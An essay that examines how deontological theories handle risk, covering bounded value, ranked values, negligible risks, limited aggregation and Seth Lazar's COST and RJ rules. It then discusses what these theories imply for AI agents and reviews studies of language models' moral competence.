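In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can use orthodox expected utility theory to answer the critics. This is surprising because making a death infinitely bad, the obvious way to give lives absolute priority in an expected value calculation, doesn't work. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three cures, with a 20%, a 1% and a tiny chance of a fatal reaction. Any fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite, so all three cures have the same expected value, and on this calculation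 the doctor has no reason to choose the safest.

The alternative is bounded value. A death has a finite disvalue, and each extra headache adds less than the one before, with the total disvalue of the headaches approaching a limit without reaching it. In Martin Smith's illustration, one headache scores −1, two score −1.5 and three score −1.75, with each headache adding half as much as the last. The total for n headaches is −(2 − 2^(1−n)), which is always above −2. If a death scores −2, it is worse than any number of headaches.

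Lee-Stronach's thesis shows how a ceiling works under risk. A donor has $1,000, enough to save one life with mosquito nets or to cure 10,000 mild headaches with aspirin. Saving the life is worth 10, and the total value of headache cures can approach 10 but never reach it. If the nets were sure to work, she should buy them, however many headaches the aspirin would cure. But almost all the nets are defective, so buying them has only a 1% chance of saving anyone. The nets' expected value is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while the 10,000 headache cures are worth about 5, so she should buy the aspirin. Saving a life can therefore have absolute priority over curing headaches without a chance of saving a life having absolute priority over a chance of curing headaches.

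The lower the ceiling, the more this protects lives. If curing headaches can never be worth more than H in total and saving a life is worth L, then enough cures will outweigh any chance of saving a life that is smaller than H/L, but no number will outweigh a larger chance. In Lee-Stronach's example H and L are both 10, so H/L is 1, and enough headache cures outweigh even a 99% chance of saving a life, which is worth 9.9. Absolute priority then applies only to certainties, which Huemer rightly says would make it pointless. Martin Smith's series has the same problem, and in it a single headache is as bad as a 50% chance of death.

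So a defender of bounded value should put the ceiling much lower. If all possible headaches together were worth at most a thousandth of a life, no number of them could justify a risk of death above 0.1%, but enough of them could justify a smaller one. The 0.1% figure is as hard to defend as any other limit, but its effect is more gradual. The number of headaches needed to justify a risk grows without bound as the risk rises towards 0.1%, whereas a simple limit treats risks just below and just above it quite differently.

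### The second donation

After buying the aspirin, Lee-Stronach's donor receives another $1,000 and faces the same choice. If the headaches she has already cured count towards the total, curing more is worth only about 0.001, so she should buy the nets. If the count starts again, the aspirin is again worth about 5, so she should buy more. According to Lee-Stronach, the joint article's solution works only if there is a principled way to decide whether to evaluate acts one at a time or in sequence.

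This is the doctor's problem again. Suppose preventing headaches, however many, can be worth at most 5% of the value of a life, and two acts each prevent a huge number of headaches at a 4% risk of death. Each act can be justified by itself, but together they carry a 7.84% risk, which preventing any number of headaches can't justify.

Both simple answers have unattractive consequences. If the count always restarts, a donor can do more good with her $1,000 by paying it in monthly instalments, even though it cures the same headaches. If the count never restarts, the value of curing a headache today depends on every headache anyone has ever cured, or at least on every one the donor has cured.

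Lee-Stronach considers an answer based on respect, drawn from Lazar's work on moral sunk costs. If the second donation would give the same people another aspirin, the person at risk of malaria could complain that the donor has passed her over twice in favour of the same people, so the reason to help them again is weaker. But in Lazar's account, the reason to improve people's wellbeing doesn't diminish, so there is no ceiling on the combined weight of small benefits, and in a single choice relieving enough headaches could still outweigh saving a life.

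Lee-Stronach's own proposal builds on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's theory of competing claims. Two people's claims compete if the donor cannot satisfy both, now or later. As long as the same person still needs a net, her claim competes with all the headaches, so they belong in one count. The donor should therefore spend the second $1,000 on nets. This also seems to solve the problem of the instalments, because they all compete with the same claim. The count starts again if a different person needs the net.

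He calls this only a sketch, and its last step has a drawback. A donor who faces a new person at risk each time is allowed to buy aspirin every time. After 100 donations she has cured a million headaches and, on average, passed up the chance to save one life. The theory would have forbidden that trade if she had faced it as a single choice, with the life certain to be saved.

Martin Smith has another reason for rejecting bounded value. He argues that it places different values on different people's wellbeing. In his series, the tenth headache adds only 1/512 as much to the total as the first, although it hurts just as much. Bounded value doesn't favour any particular person, since the total depends only on how many people suffer, not on who they are. But it does make relief for one person matter less because other people are in pain too. Lee-Stronach himself asks why the importance of one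 person's pleasure should depend on how many others are enjoying themselves.

He answers, again drawing on Voorhoeve, that the total weight of headaches has a ceiling only when they compete with something much more serious. In a choice between curing headaches and curing hangnails, every headache counts in full. This makes the ceiling less strange, but it causes a problem when nobody knows whether a life is at stake.

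### Ranked values and negligible risks

Lee-Stronach also defends a theory without a ceiling. Each outcome gets a list of scores in order of importance, and a less important score matters only when the more important ones are tied. In his example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers but might kill pedestrians. Her first score is for public safety and her second for passengers' pleasure. She works out the expected value of each score separately, then compares the options on safety first. This solves the problem of the three cures, because a 1% chance of death scores better than a 20% chance.

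By itself, though, the ranking lets the slightest difference in safety override any amount of pleasure. Lee-Stronach therefore says the official should ignore possibilities that are very unlikely compared with the likeliest one, for example those with odds worse than 1 to 99. The right cut-off is the one that would produce the best results if she followed it as a rule, and it varies with the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available. He admits that this justification depends on human limitations. An agent that could handle tiny probabilities without error would have no reason to ignore them, so it would face the original problem again.

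The rule was supposed to stop negligible risks to life from overriding pleasure, but in his example it also leads the official to choose the option that is worse for safety. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would score −1,000 for safety, so the expected score is −1. If she keeps it, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, which would score −2, so the expected score is −0.9. Keeping the limit is therefore slightly safer on average. But once she ignores the 0.1% chance, raising the limit scores 0, so she raises it.

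Martin Smith adopts the ranked scores but thinks probability is the wrong test of which risks to ignore. Suppose a woman may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million. She wants to give a friend with a headache a pill from a pile of 10 million, ten of which contain poison. The chance of poisoning the friend is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate possibility, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the woman may ignore all ten. Lazar makes the same point against thresholds with his divided weather forecast.

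Comparing each possibility with the most likely one leaves the difficulty in place, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "painkiller" and "poison", the odds against poison are about a million to one, so with a cut-off of 1 to 99 she should ignore it. If they are the 10 million separate pills, all are equally likely and she cannot ignore any of them.

Martin Smith proposes ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a lot of explanation if they happened. If a sober driver in a working car has a fatal crash on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a sudden blackout. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some needs no such explanation, since every pill was equally likely to be drawn. So the friend may drive to the pharmacy but may not hand over a pill. Probabilities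 still determine the expected values of the remaining outcomes. Dividing the outcomes more finely can change the verdict at first, but Smith proves that further division always stops making a difference at some point.

This fits how people talk about accidents, but it can give odd results. His rule forbids handing over the pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned, but allows a drive that is at least ten times as likely to kill someone. He also concedes that an outcome can be both abnormal and quite probable, so the rule might let people ignore a large risk. He finds this troubling and leaves it for later work. Bounded value avoids these difficulties because it never ignores a risk.

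### When death is only possible

One can also deny that headaches should be added up against a life. Lazar takes this approach in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018) and asks whether it still works under uncertainty. He uses duties of rescue to test which interests count. Yolanda would have to put up with a headache if that were necessary to save Xavier's life, so her interest in avoiding it doesn't count against his interest in surviving. The same is true of everyone else with a headache, so there is nothing to add up. But she wouldn't have to give up her legs to save him, so her interest in keeping them does count, and if enough people would otherwise lose their legs, their interests together could outweigh his.

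Reasoning by expected value undermines this ban. Suppose there is a 99% chance that Xavier has a fatal illness, and an independent 10% chance that a billion other people are about to get headaches. Someone can treat either Xavier or the others. Saving Xavier is worth 1,000,000, and curing each headache is worth 1 if Xavier is well and 0 if he is ill.

| | Xavier ill (99%) | Only the others ill (0.1%) | Nobody ill (0.9%) | Expected value |
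|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Xavier | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Treat the others | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

(Lazar's manuscript gives 999,000 for treating Xavier, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) The calculation favours treating the headaches, even though Xavier is almost certain to die without treatment. The ban works within each outcome, but averaging across outcomes lets headaches in an unlikely outcome outweigh a life in a likely one. With enough headaches, this happens however small the chance that Xavier is well.

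Lazar mentions bounded value as a possible repair, and a fixed ceiling on the value of curing headaches would work. If that ceiling were 100,000, a 0.1% chance of curing them would be worth at most 100. But Lee-Stronach's ceiling applies only when a life competes with the headaches. When the donor is unsure whether one does, Lee-Stronach suggests weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities and maximising expected value. In Lazar's example, that removes the ceiling in the only outcome where it is needed.

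Lazar tries instead to build risk into the ban itself. One way, the *ex ante* approach, is to compare the risks each person faces beforehand. This protects Xavier from the headaches but fails when other lives are at stake. If he faces a 50% risk of death and a billion others each face a 1 in 10 million risk, each of them would have to accept so small a risk for his sake, so the rule requires saving Xavier and letting about 100 of the others die.

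The *ex post* approach is based on the harms people would actually suffer, and weights them by probability only after deciding which ones count. In a single choice, it permits a small risk of death to prevent many headaches, but it runs into trouble when applied to policies. If a policy exposes 100,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each, one death is expected, and the approach doesn't allow any number of headaches to outweigh it. Lazar thinks this would rule out much of ordinary life, including driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate. He allows that a theory of how single acts relate to sequences of acts might solve the problem, but thinks this is unlikely.

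His preferred principle combines the two by comparing the risk to one person with the total expected harm to others. The test is whether that person would have to bear the risk to prevent the harm. Nobody has to accept a 90% risk of death to prevent any number of headaches, so Xavier keeps his priority. But Lazar thinks a person plausibly would have to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million expected headaches. When the harms are of the same kind, the larger expected total takes priority, so ten expected deaths among strangers outweigh a 50% risk to Xavier. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, rejects the search for a single model and argues that the *ex ante* approach is right for some kinds of case but not others.

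A drawback of Lazar's principle is that it protects individuals at high risk much better than it protects people in general. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so that one death is expected, and the alternative is a vast number of headaches. None of the 10,000 has a strong enough complaint about so small a risk to block the policy that imposes it. The headache sufferers have no such complaint either, since each would have to bear a headache to prevent an expected death. With neither side protected, the principle minimises expected harm, and if there are enough headaches, that probably means preventing them and accepting the expected death. Some opponents of aggregation will find this unacceptable, but Lazar accepts it because he thinks rejecting it would mean forbidding most of the small risks that people run every day.

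## A rule for permissible choice, and its use for AI

Expected value ranks a person's options, but deontologists think she may sometimes choose one that isn't the best. Lazar therefore needs a rule that determines which of the ranked options are permissible.

Lazar uses three trolley cases to show why the rule can't simply be to choose the top option. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for ten strangers, and he can save them only by diverting it onto a track where it will kill two others. He may divert it. In the second, one trolley is heading for ten strangers and another for his son. He can stop either one harmlessly, but not both. He may save his son. In the third, a trolley is heading for his son, and diverting it would kill two strangers. He may not divert it.

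These verdicts conflict if moral strength is measured on a single scale. Saving the ten must matter at least as much as not killing the two, and saving his son must matter at least as much as saving the ten. So saving his son must matter at least as much as not killing the two, and he would be permitted to divert the last trolley after all. Lazar finds it implausible to reply that the options are all finely balanced, because the verdicts would stay the same even if the numbers changed quite a lot.

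He explains this by saying that moral reasons have two kinds of strength, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Joshua Gert. Justifying strength makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong. Requiring strength makes it wrong not to do what the reason favours. The reason to save ten strangers can justify killing two people, but it can't require a father to let his son die, whereas the reason not to kill two people can require him to do so.

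### COST and RJ

Lazar's rule, which he calls COST, makes an act subjectively permissible if and only if it meets one of these conditions:

- (a) No other act is expectedly better, all things considered.
- (b) Every expectedly better act either (i) has an unreasonable extra expected cost for the agent, or (ii) is better only because the agent can expect to benefit.

One option is "expectedly better" than another if it has a higher expected value after counting all the agent's reasons. These include agent-relative reasons, which have special force for a particular person, such as a parent's reason to save her own child.

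In the invented example, lighting the burn has an expected value of +4.95 when the chance of disaster is 0.5%, and doing nothing scores 0, so clause (a) permits the firefighter to light it. She may leave the scrub alone only if lighting it would require too great a sacrifice from her, for example because the smoke would bring on a severe asthma attack. At a 2% risk, the burn scores −10.2. Doing nothing is then better and requires no sacrifice from her, so she may not light it. Clause (b)(ii) covers generosity. A woman may give a friend her ticket to a play even if she would enjoy it more than the friend would, because keeping the ticket is better only for her.

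COST also gives the right answers about Kamm's golfer. Saving the drowning child and keeping the appointment are both better than playing golf, but saving the child requires too great a sacrifice, while keeping the appointment only means giving up a game.

The trolley cases are harder for COST than Lazar suggests. He explains that a better act is required only if its extra moral benefit is great enough to make the extra cost reasonable. In both cases involving the agent's son, that cost is the son's life. Suppose that saving the ten is worth 100, not killing the two is worth 90 and saving his son is worth 40. The agent may save his son instead of the ten, so the extra benefit of saving the ten, 60, must be too little to require the sacrifice. But he may not kill the two to save his son, so the extra benefit of not killing them, only 50, must be enough to require it. Other numbers don't help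 if the values simply add up, because saving the ten has to be worth at least as much as not killing the two.

Lazar can avoid this problem by saying that a person must bear a greater burden to avoid killing than to save lives. Most deontologists would agree, but much of the theory then depends on an unstated standard for what counts as "unreasonable".

His more schematic rule, RJ, avoids this problem. It weights every reason by its probability, and permits an act if there are no requiring reasons against it or if the justifying and requiring reasons for it together outweigh the requiring reasons against it. Suppose saving the ten has a strength of 100 as a reason for acting but only 30 as a requirement, saving his son has a strength of 50 as a reason for acting, and not killing the two has a strength of 80 as a requirement. All three verdicts then follow. RJ also lets someone hold that turning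 a trolley to save five people by killing one is permitted but not required, whereas COST requires it if it is the better act and costs the agent nothing. But RJ doesn't explain where the strengths come from.

### Would AI agents all be consequentialists?

In a short passage of *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar gives AI as a further reason to develop a deontological decision theory. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

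1. Engineers are building artificial agents that make consequential decisions.
2. AI is grounded in probability theory and decision theory.
3. Standard decision theory always selects the option with the highest expected value.
4. Unless deontologists develop an alternative, engineers will build agents that follow the standard theory.
5. So without a deontological decision theory, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists".

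He adds that machines may be better able than people to apply a criterion of permissibility directly, because within a narrow domain they can process far more information and they don't panic.

The first premise was already true in 2020, when Lazar could point to self-driving vehicles and stock-trading algorithms, and companies now deploy language models as agents too. The second premise fits a system that scores its possible actions and takes the one with the highest score, but it fits language models less well. They learn to predict text written by people, and developers then train them further with example answers, human ratings or written principles. This training often maximises a score, but the score can depend on honesty as easily as on good outcomes.

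The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker, for a reason Lazar gives later in the same paper. Standard decision theory can accommodate most deontological prohibitions if the values include agent-relative reasons. For example, a machine that maximised expected value could still refuse to kill one person to save five, if its values gave enough weight to not killing anyone itself. But the theory cannot accommodate permission to do less than the best, so the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that AI agents built on the standard theory would lack this permission.

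As for the fourth premise, language models seem to have picked up deontological reasoning without anyone supplying a decision theory for it. The most relevant study in MINT Lab's literature review, *Language Model Moral Competence*, is by Samway and colleagues (2025), who gave 640 variants of the trolley problem to more than 50 models. The models used more deontological reasons when thinking a case through, and more consequentialist ones when explaining an answer afterwards. In another study it covers, by Yuan and colleagues (2024), larger models had stronger deontological tendencies, but even the best models were consistent only 60–80% of the time when the researchers reworded a dilemma.

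So AI agents probably won't all be consequentialists. But a model that cites duties may not act on them. Trolley problems also usually state the outcome of each choice, so they reveal little about how a model weighs a small probability of breaching a duty, which is the problem Lazar's theory addresses.

### Whose costs count?

Both exceptions in COST depend on the agent having interests. *Duty and Doubt* does not consider an agent without any, so this argument extends the rule and is not Lazar's own. If nothing is good or bad for an AI system, neither exception can apply to it, and only clause (a) is left. The system must then always choose the act with the highest expected value, so the rule would not give it the alternative to maximising that it was supposed to provide. The values the system maximised could still reflect duties and rights.

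One could instead count the losses to the person the system acts for. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to buy the last ticket to a play, and a stranger who would enjoy it more also wants it. The assistant should let the stranger have the ticket if only its own losses count, but if the user's losses count, it may buy the ticket, as the user could have done herself. This approach is harder to apply to a system that sets insurance premiums for a company, since it is doubtful that a company may put its own interests first as a person may.

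Lazar discussed a related problem in a 2024 podcast interview, which the AI company Imbue published as *Seth Lazar, Australian National University*. He did not want AI agents to do things for their users that the users would not be permitted to do themselves, and he worried that aligning an agent only with its user's interests would lead to this. On this view, an assistant could be permitted to do at most what its user may do.

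He also said that many moral constraints on people are "fundamentally conditional on the kinds of agents that we are". He thinks much of morality deals with the fact that people cannot communicate instantly and with perfect transparency. Agents that could, and that could keep their agreements, might need a very different morality. If he is right, adapting a rule written for people so that a machine can use it may take more than a new account of costs.

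### From decision theory to moral competence

Lazar led Humanising Machine Intelligence at ANU, a multidisciplinary project on the morality, law and politics of data and AI. His CV lists a grant of A$5.5 million for it in 2019. The team included the philosopher Katie Steele, who had also worked with him and Buchak on the earlier ethics and risk grant. Lazar also organised a workshop called "Decision Theory and AI" in 2019. But he gave a talk in 2018 and 2020 called "Machine Ethics: A Solution in Search of a Problem", which suggests some doubt about the idea of building ethics into machines.

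In the interview with Imbue, Lazar said that language models make it possible to return to "top down-type approaches" to AI ethics, which had been closed off when researchers had to put complex moral concepts into mathematical form. Engineers can now rely on a model's understanding of ordinary language. This makes a formal theory like his own less necessary, at least for getting moral concepts into a machine. In 2024 he and three colleagues received US$50,000 from OpenAI for a project on giving language model agents a "moral conscience".

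Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In all but one, models had to give verdicts on cases, and 52 compared the answers with some reference standard, such as the judgements of paid online workers. Lazar and his co-authors think this is a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most hard cases. They would rather test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, justifies its answers, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. They also object that almost all the papers used tidy stories in which every detail matters, so the model doesn't have to work out which details are relevant. Only three papers tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

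### Noticing what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, including Lazar, tried to fill these gaps in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They gave six models 12 short moral dilemmas from published research and asked which features mattered, how much and why, what the person in the dilemma should do, and what further information might be relevant. They asked 22 members of the public the same questions and kept the best answer to each dilemma. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

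The experiment was repeated with 12 new stories, 586 new assessors and professional philosophers as an additional comparison group. The new stories had less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, a volunteer visits a home to see whether the family can adopt a cat. The weather is warm, a train passes, and the three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to notice the signs.

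The table gives each model's score relative to the public. A positive score means assessors tended to prefer the model's answers, and a dash means there was no statistically significant difference.

| Model | Noticing what matters, published cases | Noticing what matters, new cases | Identifying missing information, published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – | +0.17 |
| OpenAI o1 | +0.24 | – | – |
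| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | +0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | +0.20 |

The scores are log-odds, so +0.33 means the model's answer would win about 58% of comparisons with the human answer, and −0.35 means about 41%. These are modest differences. On the new cases, three models were worse than the public at noticing what mattered, and the other three were about as good. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

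Four models beat the public at identifying missing information in the published cases, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in the new ones. The researchers asked every model what else it would be useful to know, whereas an agent at work has to realise that it should ask. The result therefore doesn't show whether any of these models would have stopped to find out more before acting.

The human answers also had an advantage, since Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several for each case but used each model's first answer. The new cases differed from the old ones in several ways, so the irrelevant detail may not explain the whole drop. For instance, the models could have seen the published dilemmas in training. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

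Surprisingly, the assessors did not prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's. The philosophers' answers may have been no better, or untrained assessors may not have been able to tell. It is therefore unclear how much a comparison with human answers can prove. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes a test that needs no human baseline and checks for structural conditions that competent moral reasoning should meet.

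### Bargaining with limited resources

Lazar is also one of twelve co-authors of *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which takes a quite different approach to moral choice. It starts from contractualism, the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms takes time, information and computing power, so the paper proposes that AI systems choose among shortcuts, using a simple rule for a routine case and simulating a negotiation when the case is unusual and the stakes are high.

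One way they make this precise is to measure an arrangement by multiplying together everyone's gains from it. If two people gain 4 and 5, the product is 20. If they gain 8 and 1, the total gain is still 9, but the product is only 8, so the measure favours arrangements that benefit everyone. The system should choose the method of thinking, m, that maximises

E[product of everyone's gains − cost of using m],

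where E stands for the expected value, given the system's uncertainty about what people want. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile only if it improves the expected result by more than it costs.

Levine and colleagues tested four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the easy half, breaking a rule would do real harm for a small benefit to one party. In the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone, as when an agent needs a protected file from a colleague nobody can reach. Models told to follow rules used little computation but often failed the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods used an intermediate amount and still did well. Being told to choose helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

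The near-perfect score shows that models can follow the method, but not that the method gives the morally right answer. The researchers set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and in the negotiation prompt they told the models to look for the same thing. The experiment also shows that the method costs more.

Like Lazar's work, this approach deals with imperfect information, but it reverses much of his theory. In *Duty and Doubt*, expected value gives the basic ranking, and rights and duties help determine the values. In Resource Rational Contractualism, maximising expected value is one shortcut among several, for use when a full negotiation would take too many resources. The negotiation prompt even includes the instruction to "ignore all prior assumptions about rights, virtue, and so on". Lazar had looked for a criterion and thought philosophers could contribute little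 to decision procedures, whereas Resource Rational Contractualism is a theory of which procedure to use.

### How much carried over

The passage in *Duty and Doubt* is the clearest case of Lazar himself connecting his theory of risk with AI. Other connections are inferences. For example, his earlier point about morally required research fits well with the later studies, which consider whether a model can detect when it needs more information. But *Discerning What Matters* and the paper on contractualism cite none of his work on risk, and neither tests COST or RJ.

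His book plans also suggest that he has moved away from the theory. His 2026 CV lists only one book in preparation, *The Algorithmic City*, which is about power, justice and AI and grew out of lectures he gave at Stanford in 2023. *Duty Under Doubt* is not listed as in preparation. He told Imbue that he turned to the political philosophy of AI because he came to see machine learning as the most significant extension of the capabilities of the powerful since the invention of law. That is a reason to study who controls AI, and it has little to do with how an agent should weigh risks.

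Moral choice by machines has nevertheless become the largest part of his lab's work. MINT Lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action*, a plan for 2026 to 2028, gives 70% of the programme to "normative competence", 20% to governing AI agents and 10% to philosophy for a world with artificial general intelligence. The lab wants to measure whether models notice what matters, connect it to reasons, turn those reasons into verdicts and judge consistently. It also wants to know whether models that reason well when asked can apply that understanding when they act. The four abilities don't include handling risk, though the lab says the list is incomplete. One of the plan's eight projects tests moral reasoning about military targeting, where an agent would have to decide whether to kill someone who may be innocent, the problem Lazar began with.
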